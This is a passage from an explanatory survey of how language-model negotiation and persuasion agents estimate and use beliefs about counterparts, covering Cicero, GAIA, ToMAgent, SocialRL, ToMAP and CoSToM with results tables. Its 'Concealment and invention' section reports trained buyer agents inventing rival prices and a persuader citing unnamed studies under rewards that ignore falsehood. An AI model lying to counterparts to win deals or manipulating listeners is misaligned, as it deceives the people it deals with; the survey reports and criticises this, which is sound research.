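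After predicting the other players' moves, Cicero chose the move with the highest expected value for itself, with a small bonus for moves that fitted what it had said. It then formed an intent, which combined a planned move for itself with a move for the player it was writing to. For the other player, it chose whichever reasonably likely move was best for Cicero. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turned the intent into a message. For instance, an intent to enter Bulgaria with support from Italy's partner could become "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

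To teach the model this link, Bakhtin and colleagues had to label millions of human messages with the moves they referred to. They trained a second model on apparently honest conversations and used it to infer the moves each message implied. The moves players actually made would have been unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

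Experts then judged messages written for 126 game situations. When the model was given an intent, they rated 92.9 per cent of its messages consistent with the plan and 37.3 per cent notably good. When it was given the board but no intent, the figures were 83.3 and 29.4 per cent.

Cicero also changed its plans in response to what people wrote. In one position, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent and attacked. When England agreed only if France also abandoned two territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left its armies on the coast. England's reply affected both Cicero's estimate and its move, as it should if Cicero uses its beliefs to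 choose moves.

### What Cicero's filters caught

Before sending a message, Cicero passed it through several filters. One group of 16 classifiers caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter removed messages that made the planned moves seem less likely. In its test, it rejected 24 per cent of all messages but removed only 65 per cent of the messages that experts had marked as contradicting the plan.

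The third filter estimated payoffs. Because Cicero normally wrote about the moves it intended to make, it risked telling an enemy where it would attack. For each draft, the program predicted how all the players would act after reading it and rejected drafts that lowered the value of Cicero's planned move. The filter roughly applies the expected-payoff rule to whole messages, and it would stop a keeper from revealing where the watch is. Experts preferred the accepted message to the rejected one 62 per cent of the time.

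Cicero played 40 games and averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Negotiation periods lasted five minutes, which Bakhtin and colleagues think helped its occasional mistakes pass as human ones.

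These results don't show how much the messages contributed, since Cicero was also planning its moves with a strong value estimate. They also come from a game with a precise list of legal moves and dialogue from 40,408 recorded human games, and few negotiators have either. An intent could only describe moves, so Cicero couldn't plan to ask a question, explain itself or reveal a fact at a useful moment. It also considered only the current turn, so it ignored how a message might affect the other player's trust later.

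### Offers from a solver

Newer language models can write a decent message about almost any offer without training on the game, so recent negotiation agents use the model to read and write messages and a program to do the arithmetic.

Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, use a linear programming solver, a standard tool for maximising a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. It suits the camping game, where each camper's score is a weighted sum of packages. On each turn, the agent goes through three stages:

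1. A language model interprets the counterpart's behaviour, including its likely priorities and whether its latest offer was generous or selfish.
2. The solver produces candidate offers. The agent follows a tit-for-tat principle, answering concessions with concessions and firmness with firmness.
3. The agent chooses among the candidates by assessing each one strategically and estimating the probability that the counterpart will accept it.

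The third stage adds the term missing from Cui and Lin's score. Kwon and colleagues report that in simulations and human evaluations, the agent adapted when its opponent's stance shifted and achieved favourable outcomes. They also propose using it to coach human negotiators, because it can recommend offers and give feedback on strategy.

How much risk of a walk-away the agent should take depends on its purpose, even when it has an estimate of the chance of acceptance. Someone who negotiates hundreds of small contracts should aim for a higher average payoff. Someone selling their only house may prefer a lower price to a high chance of no sale, and the utility U should then reflect that preference.

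*Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)* (Kitashima, Higa and Fujita, March 2026) leaves more of the decision to the model. A program offers several ready-made bargaining strategies, and the model must consult it at least once per turn before choosing its action. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) requires even less. Its prompt instructs the agent to calculate a deal's utility in code before offering it, and forbids deals with negative utility. This protects the agent from arithmetic errors but doesn't predict what the counterpart will accept.

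### A planner that practises against resistance

Solvers work when moves have prices or quantities. When an agent is persuading someone to give to charity, no formula gives the value of moves such as appealing to emotion or telling a story, but the agent can learn their value by trying them.

In *Battling against Tough Resister*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a planner of this kind, called GAIA. A language model first reads the conversation and infers the other party's emotion, next action and goal. The planner, a small language model (RoBERTa), uses these inferences to pick a persuasive strategy from a fixed list. GPT-3.5 then writes a message following the instruction for that strategy.

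The planner first learned from human dialogues labelled with strategies. It then trained as the persuader against a second planner, the resister, which chose strategies for refusing. The rewards were zero-sum, so both improved together. This addresses the fault in the Craigslist experiment, where the practice partner never learned to resist. Wang and colleagues also kept resisters of varying skill so that the persuader wouldn't adapt to just one.

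GAIA was tested on the Craigslist task, on dialogues with people posting hate speech and on appeals for charity, with language models playing the other party. The table shows how often each method achieved its goal within the allowed number of turns. TRIP is an earlier planner that also trained with varied simulated users.

| Method | Haggling | Hate speech | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no planning | 42.9% | 40.2% | 10.5% |
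| Search through possible continuations | 47.1% | 52.1% | 24.6% |
| TRIP | 65.9% | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| GAIA | 69.3% | 64.3% | 56.2% |

The search method is closest to the expected-payoff rule, since it explores how the conversation might continue before choosing an act. It did much worse than the trained planners, probably because its forecasts came from a general model that had not been trained on the task.

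Removing GAIA's explicit inferences about the other party lowered its success rate modestly, from 69.3 to 66.1 per cent in haggling and from 64.3 to 62.6 per cent in the hate-speech task. Training it against a resister with no planner lowered success more, by 5.7 and 5.1 points. Even without the inferences, GAIA did about as well as TRIP, so most of its information about likely replies was already in the planner's weights. GAIA also receives only one predicted next action, whereas the formula would weigh several by their probabilities.

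GAIA's advantage over TRIP was largest against the strongest resisters (49.2 per cent to 44.1) and smaller against weak ones (60.3 to 57.7). When people read the haggling dialogues and judged whether the persuasion had worked, GAIA led 59 per cent to 54. But the tests involved no real customers or donors, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how useful GAIA is outside the three benchmarks. The training is also expensive.

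### Wrong forecasts and too many sentences

An agent with a perfect estimate of its counterpart's ranking can still choose badly if it predicts the wrong reply. In the worked example, suppose the firewood-lover accepts offer X only 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it resents getting no food. X then averages 16.2 points, less than the 17 from offer Y. An agent that is certain that X will be accepted will still choose X.

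The reply can also depend on tone, which none of the offer calculations include. MIT Sloan describes a negotiation competition in which warm AI agents consistently got better outcomes. Other agents routinely walked away from one that was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found less effect in supply-chain bargaining, where the agents exchange structured numerical offers. When the researchers removed the text messages, the differences between models from different companies largely remained, and for five models the buyer's share showed no detectable change. A program that predicts replies from the offer alone may therefore work reasonably well for structured bids, but it is riskier in open conversation.

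The number of possible messages is a harder limit. A program can score 64 splits in an instant, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Even a short list of candidates requires many forecasts. If an agent considers ten messages and samples five replies to each under each of six possible rankings, it makes 300 forecasts for a single turn. Looking one exchange further ahead would take another 50 for each of those, or 15,000 more. Developers can do some of this lookahead in advance and use the results as training data.

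Systems that choose among acts avoid this problem by leaving out detail. The Craigslist manager could decide to answer a question but not what the answer should be, because its "inform" act had no content. That was enough for "How old is the TV?", since the answer is in the listing, but it wouldn't be enough for a camper deciding whether to admit that water is their lowest priority, where the main strategic choice is which fact to reveal.

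Separating the move from the wording also creates the risk that the words won't match the move. This risk is easy to control for explicit terms such as price. In Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench, a program first sets the simulated counterpart's action and price. A language model then writes the message, with instructions to repeat the exact price and add no new information. A few lines of code can check that the message states the correct price.

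Hints are harder to check. Suppose the program has the model offer the runner all the water in return for food and firewood, and the model writes, "Take the water, we hardly need it anyway." The offer matches the plan, but the runner has learned that the neighbour hardly needs the water and can ask for something more. Cicero's payoff filter could in principle catch a sentence like this, but only if its forecast of the runner's reaction is good.

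An agent's moves follow its estimated beliefs even less closely when a language model does the planning. Cui and Lin's smaller model imitates their Bayesian agent but works without the program that scores the splits. The smaller model had the counterpart's ranking right on 116 decision turns, but on 67 of those turns its action differed from the one the program would have chosen from the model's stated beliefs.

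## Training the model to act on its beliefs

Training a model to copy good examples evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use its beliefs. Cui and Lin's small model learned from an agent that always used its beliefs, but it still often failed to use its own. Other teams train on outcomes, either by keeping the beliefs that led to good conversations or by rewarding good deals directly. This changes the model's weights permanently, whereas in the test-time training on SimpleToM, the program reset the weights after every question.

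### Keeping the beliefs that helped

Hwang and colleagues built ToMAgent, which trains a model to write descriptions of mental states that help it reach its goal. They produced the training data in six steps:

1. They took social scenes with two characters, each with a private goal, and cut the conversations off after at most four turns, before either character had succeeded.
2. The model wrote two alternative descriptions of what the characters were thinking. Each covered at least three of five topics: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge.
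3. For each description, the model wrote two possible next messages, which made four candidates.
4. The model and a larger partner model continued the conversation from each candidate for up to four turns.
5. A third model, Gemini Flash, scored from 0 to 10 how far each character had reached its goal. Hwang and colleagues kept the candidates with an average of at least 9 across the two characters, or the best candidate if none scored that high.
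6. They trained the original model on the surviving descriptions and messages.

If *H* is the conversation so far, *m* a surviving description and *u* the message that went with it, the training reduces

loss = −log P(m | H) − log P(u | H, m)

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the description given the conversation, and to the message given the conversation and the description. Step 4 is the kind of lookahead that the expected-payoff rule requires, but it happens before the agent is in use. At run time, ToMAgent needs only one extra model call per turn, which took about 4.5 seconds on a single graphics processor.

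This procedure selects descriptions that are useful, whether or not they are true. For example, the model might write that a friend is cold and anxious, then suggest sharing the only blanket. If the friend agrees out of politeness, the procedure keeps the description even though it was wrong about the anxiety. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to recover a character's true mental state. The loss also doesn't require the model to use the description, because the conversation alone may be enough to predict the message.

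They tested ToMAgent on Sotopia, a benchmark of 90 scenes, each played by five pairs of characters. By their count, 36 scenes allow both characters to succeed fully, 28 call for compromise, 13 are about persuasion and 13 put the goals in direct conflict. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scores how far each character reached its goal (0 to 10), what the conversation did to the relationship (−5 to 5) and how much the character learned (0 to 10). The table shows goal scores on the 14 hardest scenes, averaged over the two characters, both played by the same version of the model.

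| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no description | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, prompted to write a description | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on messages only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on descriptions only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

ToMAgent scored 0.62 to 0.83 points higher than the version trained only on messages, so the descriptions helped beyond what good example messages provided. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on descriptions alone did nearly as well as ToMAgent. Three other judge models broadly agreed with GPT-5-mini, but when scores were averaged across all four judges, the description-only version of Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than ToMAgent (6.05 to 6.00).

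Hwang and colleagues also paired ToMAgent with untrained partners of four sizes and compared its goal score with that of a model only prompted to write descriptions. The 7B agent scored 0.15 to 0.55 points higher than the prompted model with three partners and the same with the fourth. The 3B agent scored higher with two partners and lower with the other two. Selecting messages by the average of both characters' scores probably explains part of this pattern, since it favours messages that also help the partner. ToMAgent succeeded more often than the untrained model by offering compromises and solutions, which suits friends sharing one blanket better than a buyer bargaining with a seller.

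### Rewarding only the final deal

In SocialRL, Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model played many games, and the training made choices that led to better results more likely. Each game gave one reward between 0 and 1 when it ended. Most of the rewards left out the partner's interests, and none depended on what the model believed about its partner.

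A buyer's reward is the share of the bargaining range it captured, similar to the formula Oh and colleagues gave their buyers. In the Craigslist game, the range runs from the listing price down to the buyer's private target. If the listing price is $275 and the target is $209, a deal at $250 earns a reward of 0.38, and any deal at or below the target earns 1.

The reward for the camping game depends partly on how well a camper could reasonably have done. A program lists the efficient splits in which neither camper would prefer the other's packages, and finds the camper's best score among them. The reward rises most steeply around that score, which is 22 points for the runner, who ranked water first. Under Hua and colleagues' formula, the runner's actual 19 points would give a reward of 0.42, and 22 points would give 0.55.

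They trained a separate specialist for each of six tasks:

| Task | What the parties settle | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | Price of a second-hand item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | Five terms of employment | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
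| Calendar | Time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | Price, with a private limit on each side | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

On average, the specialists matched GPT-5.2, a far larger model, though GPT-5.5 was well ahead of both. Most of the improvement came from the two price games and the calendar. In the camping game, where an agent has to work out what the other side wants, the gain was only 0.027.

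Hua and colleagues also combined the skills in one model by training it on the tasks in sequence, and the order affected its scores. Calendar training roughly halved the untrained model's Craigslist score, from 0.318 to 0.167, so they put the calendar first and the price games later. This model averaged 0.627 over the six tasks, compared with about 0.58 for a random order and 0.562 for an order chosen to perform badly. A method that needed less compute, in which one model learned from five of the specialists, reached 0.597 after 60 training steps.

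In the transcripts, the Craigslist buyer opened below its own target in 3 per cent of games before training and 78 per cent afterwards. For the $275 listing, the untrained buyer opened at its $209 target and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250 and paid $190. In the calendar task, the trained specialist arranged a meeting in 74 per cent of games, compared with 92 per cent for a model that hadn't trained on the task, but it got its user's favourite slot in 38 per cent of games instead of 16 per cent.

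None of this requires an estimate of a particular seller. A buyer that opens low and concedes slowly with everyone will do better than one that opens at its limit. The transfer results fit this reading. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491 with no practice on that task, but slightly lowered the Job Interview score, where the best offer depends more on what the other side values. Training on outcomes can teach a model to use its beliefs when doing so improves the outcome, but a better outcome doesn't show that the model has learned to use them.

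### Infer, act, anticipate

In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues made the beliefs explicit by requiring the model, at each decision, to infer the counterpart's preferences, choose its action and anticipate the counterpart's next action. They call this structure a scaffold and tested it on four of the six tasks.

Prompting the untrained 4B model to follow the scaffold lowered its average utility from 0.454 to 0.353, and its utility in the job interview from 0.476 to 0.221. Inaccurate forecasts may have contributed. The model correctly identified the counterpart's preferences 61.8 per cent of the time, but correctly predicted the counterpart's next action only about 54 per cent of the time.

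GPT-5.2 then played the games with the scaffold, and the small model was trained on the transcripts without reinforcement learning. One version of the small model learned from the complete reasoning traces and another only from the actions.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on actions | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
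| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

The full traces outperformed actions on every task, but more than half of the total gain came from Craigslist. The average gain on the other three tasks was 0.025. When one model was trained on all four tasks together, the full traces still scored higher, at 0.525 versus 0.495.

Training on the traces raised the accuracy of next-action predictions by roughly 30 percentage points and the accuracy of inferred preferences to between 63 and 71 per cent. Trained versions of the model that predicted the next action better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little relation to utility. Hua and colleagues conclude that an agent must anticipate how its counterpart will respond to a particular move, as well as know what the counterpart wants.

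### Which belief is worth estimating

That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. The model learned both to predict and to act from the same traces, so a version that learned more from them would tend to be better at both, even if its predictions had no effect on its actions. Accuracy about preferences also changed by less than ten points, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

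An agent's own play also affects how predictable its counterpart is. A buyer who offers a third of the asking price can be almost certain of a refusal, whereas one who makes a borderline offer can't. Firm bargaining could therefore raise both the agent's utility and the accuracy of its predictions. The order of the scaffold raises another doubt, because if the model writes its forecast after choosing its action, the forecast can't have influenced that action. It could still help on the next turn, or practice at forecasting could improve the model's choices in general, but neither is the same as comparing the likely replies to several moves and picking the best.

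Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, describe a related problem with learning from recorded conversations. People often concede when they already expect a deal, so a model can learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether conceding causes agreement. Transcripts show P(Y | h, a), the probability of reply Y after history *h* and a move *a* that the speaker chose. A negotiator needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of that reply if the negotiator makes the move regardless of why others made it. The GPT-5.2 traces are recorded conversations of this kind. Hua and colleagues tested the trained model on moves it chose itself, but such a test can't show how the counterpart would have answered moves the model didn't make.

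Few studies have tested such forecasts on people. Jiang and Wang reviewed 106 evaluations of systems that model other agents and found two, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots, that compared a forecast with a real person's response to a move chosen by the system or the experimenter. None of the 25 works on language models that they checked in full had done this. Jiang and Wang propose an experiment in which an agent forecasts a person's reply to both a concession and a restated offer, then sends one of the two, chosen by coin toss. Better forecasts might still not lead to better decisions. In the tutoring study, by Mandel and colleagues, predictions improved while the reward of the selected teaching policy fell.

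The results still give developers a reason to work on forecasting replies. A counterpart's preferences affect the payoff mainly through the counterpart's replies, and the 4B model already inferred preferences moderately well but negotiated badly. But an agent needs to know those preferences to think of good moves. A neighbour who doesn't know that the runner wants water may never consider offering all of it.

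### A persuader with a model of its listener

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) comes closer to a causal test because it varies the belief information and measures the effect. Its persuader, a 3-billion-parameter model, tries to persuade another model to accept a claim. Before each message, the persuader receives three objections the listener might hold and an estimate of how far the listener agrees with each. In one example, the persuader argues against the office of US vice president. The estimates indicate that the listener fully agrees that vice presidents support the president's work (8 out of 8) but is undecided about the value of their tie-breaking vote in the Senate (4 out of 8), which is an easier point to attack.

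The persuader writes the objections itself, while a small classifier estimates the listener's agreement with the claim from the conversation. The classifier learned from about 25,000 cases in which a listener model stated its attitude. It chose the correct level of agreement out of five 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.7 per cent for a prompted GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning then rewards the persuader for each message that moves the listener towards agreeing with the claim.

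The table shows how many points out of 100 the listener's agreement rose over three exchanges, averaged over three collections of topics. The listener was Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in training.

| Persuader (Qwen2.5-3B) | Rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no belief information | 8.4 |
| Untrained, with objections and estimated attitudes | 8.2 |
| Trained without belief information | 14.7 |
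| Trained with objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained with objections and estimated attitudes (ToMAP) | 19.2 |
| Trained with objections and true attitudes | 19.4 |

The belief information did not help the untrained model, so Han and colleagues conclude that a small model must learn how to use it. Withholding it from the trained persuader reduced the effect from 19.2 to 14.5 points, which is good evidence that the model used it. Some of that loss may have come from removing text that the model had learned to expect, and a control with another listener's attitudes would have ruled this out. Training was less effective with the objections alone, so the benefit came from knowing how firmly the listener held each one. Using the listener's true attitudes instead of the estimates added almost nothing, so the estimates didn't need to be very accurate.

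Results differed with the other two listeners. With Llama-3.1-8B, this persuader did slightly worse than the one trained without belief information (11.3 points compared with 12.9). With Phi-4, it did about as well as the untrained model (22.0 compared with 21.5). Across all three listeners it averaged 17.5 points, compared with 14.6 for training without belief information and 12.5 for GPT-4o. All the listeners were language models. Human experts who read 100 of the conversations agreed with the listener's stated attitude 78 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that the arguments would persuade people.

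Han and colleagues warn that others could misuse such persuaders to manipulate opinion. They argue that people should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out.

### Concealment and invention

Training made SocialRL's buyers less likely to reveal private information. In the Craigslist game, 52.7 per cent of the untrained buyer's messages mentioned its private target price. This fell to 1.0 per cent after the buyer learned to imitate example negotiations, before any reinforcement learning. In Marketplace, 62 per cent of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay, and training almost eliminated this.

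After the imitation stage, the Craigslist buyer also cited comparable items and outside prices more often, in 29.6 per cent of its messages, up from 3.7 per cent. The game supplies no such prices, so the buyer invented some of these comparisons. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation. Reinforcement learning then made the buyer more likely to say that an offer was final or that its limit was firm.

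Keeping a target price private is ordinary selective disclosure, which most people would want from an agent that bargains for them, but inventing a rival price is lying. The reward in these games depends only on the agreed price, so an agent can be rewarded for either tactic if it lowers the price. Similarly, ToMAP's reward penalises repetition and excessive length but not falsehood, although the prompt forbids unverified information. In one printed conversation, the persuader says that case studies show unemployment persisting for years after rises in the minimum wage, but doesn't name any of the studies.

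Developers could check claims during training too, and reduce the reward for any claim that neither the listing nor the agent's instructions support. Without a penalty like this, training an agent to use beliefs about its counterpart may also teach it which falsehoods the counterpart will believe.

### The habits of a helpful assistant

Hua and colleagues think the untrained model's weaknesses came from its earlier training as an assistant. Developers train chat models to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus, because users like these qualities. An agent with the same habits may give away its user's private information, or treat any agreement as a success. On this view, the model may know what the counterpart wants and even what a good negotiator would do, but still act on its habit of being accommodating. This is a different problem from lacking the ability or needing a reminder.

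Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, saw the same behaviour in other models. Acting as buyers, the models often accepted poor offers within a few turns, revealed their price limits or exceeded their budgets to close a deal. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the prices of 802 Amazon products, with a reward based on the final price and no labels for beliefs. At first the model opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, but many talks then ended in deadlock. Later it learned to support low offers with arguments. After training, it captured more of the bargaining range than models over ten times its size.

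A few rounds of training changed the buyers a lot, which suggests that they already had part of the ability. The 4B model had less of it. In the price games, it so rarely opened with a low offer that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward, so Hua and colleagues first trained it to imitate examples.

Neither team tested the proposed cause directly. They could have compared a model before and after its assistant training, or asked the 4B model what opening price it would recommend to someone else. If it recommended a low price but then opened at its own limit, that would show it can pick a good opening price but doesn't do so when it bargains for itself. A small model may also simply be bad at bargaining. GPT-5.5, which is also a general-purpose assistant, scored 0.985 in Marketplace, so assistant habits don't prevent good bargaining in a capable enough model.

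If habits are to blame, the harmful ones involve disclosure and concessions more than politeness. During SocialRL training, the share of polite messages in the camping game rose from 16 to 59 per cent, while the share of games in which the agent conceded too much fell from 17.3 to 13.6 per cent. Imitating examples without reinforcement learning raised the share of games with excessive concessions to 29.4 per cent.

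### Changing the activations

*CoSToM* trains the model's internal representation of beliefs instead of its words or its results. It uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the encoder, reads the dialogue. Activations from one of the encoder's layers are then inserted into the other copy, the decoder, which answers questions such as how much each camper wants food, water and firewood.

The researchers first used this arrangement to look for the layers that hold information about mental states. The decoder answered best with activations from early layers. With Llama-3-8B, it identified one camper's desires correctly 41 per cent of the time using layer 2 and 2 per cent using layer 24. The researchers conclude that the model represents mental states mainly in its early layers. But early activations are still close to the original words, so the decoder may in effect have read the dialogue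 and worked out the answer itself. With layer 2, it was almost exactly as accurate as the ordinary model was with the text (40 per cent).

To train the model, the researchers compare the decoder's answer with a human annotator's label and adjust small sets of extra weights in the encoder's early layers until the answers improve. The decoder's weights stay fixed. After training, the decoder receives the improved activations with an instruction to write the next message. The researchers trained the negotiation version on 1,335 labelled examples, after which the decoder could recover the same camper's desires from layer 24 in 51 per cent of cases.

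Three graduate students rated single replies to 100 negotiation dialogues on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored how well each reply reflected the other person's mental state and how effective its strategy was.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: mental state | Llama-3-8B: strategy | Qwen2.5-7B: mental state | Qwen2.5-7B: strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.165 | 0.460 | 0.140 | 0.450 |
| MindDial, prompted | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.160 | 0.420 |
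| MindDial, trained on the same labels | 0.360 | 0.515 | 0.190 | 0.480 |
| Training across all the decoder's layers too | 0.310 | 0.560 | 0.235 | 0.515 |
| *CoSToM* | 0.485 | 0.595 | 0.565 | 0.680 |

The replies improved on both measures, more clearly for Qwen. GPT-5.1 rated the strategy in the Llama replies slightly higher with the broader training (0.576 versus 0.571).

The strategy scores also favor cooperative negotiation. The scoring guide reserves full marks for a balanced trade offered in highly cooperative language, and gives 0.2 to a reply that considers only the speaker's own interest. The $150 opening that worked so well for SocialRL's buyer would score poorly. Nobody played the negotiations to the end, so the ratings can't show whether the replies would have led to better deals.

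*CoSToM* changes activations, but it doesn't show whether a particular belief inside the model affects its choices. The training makes beliefs in general easier to read out, and may improve the model's understanding of the dialogue in other ways.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labels for beliefs | Practice conversations | Help from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMAgent | None | Short simulated continuations | A partner and a judge of goals |
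| SocialRL, outcome reward | None | Whole games with a score | Opponents, plus example negotiations for the price games |
| SocialRL, reasoning traces | None from people | Games played by the teacher | A strong teacher (GPT-5.2) |
| ToMAP | Attitudes stated by a listener model | Conversations with that listener | The listener |
| *CoSToM* | Annotations by people | None | None |

All five require training the speaking model, and *CoSToM* also needs access to its activations. Developers who use a closed model can still give it estimates from a separate predictor, but they may gain little. Adding ToMAP's objections and attitudes to the prompt raised GPT-4o's effect on the listener from 10.2 to 11.7 points, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed at about 11. Asking GPT-4o to think for longer, without any information about the listener, raised its effect to 12.1 points.

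When a task has a clear score, such as a price, rewarding the outcome is simplest because nobody has to decide what a correct belief is. However, the agent may learn to use the same routine with every counterpart. Training on reasoning traces takes less compute and leaves a written belief that people can inspect, but the student model also copies the teacher's mistakes. For open conversation with no final score, a developer has to rely on a judge model, as ToMAgent does, or on a listener's stated attitude. The agent then learns what that judge scores highly or what sways that listener.
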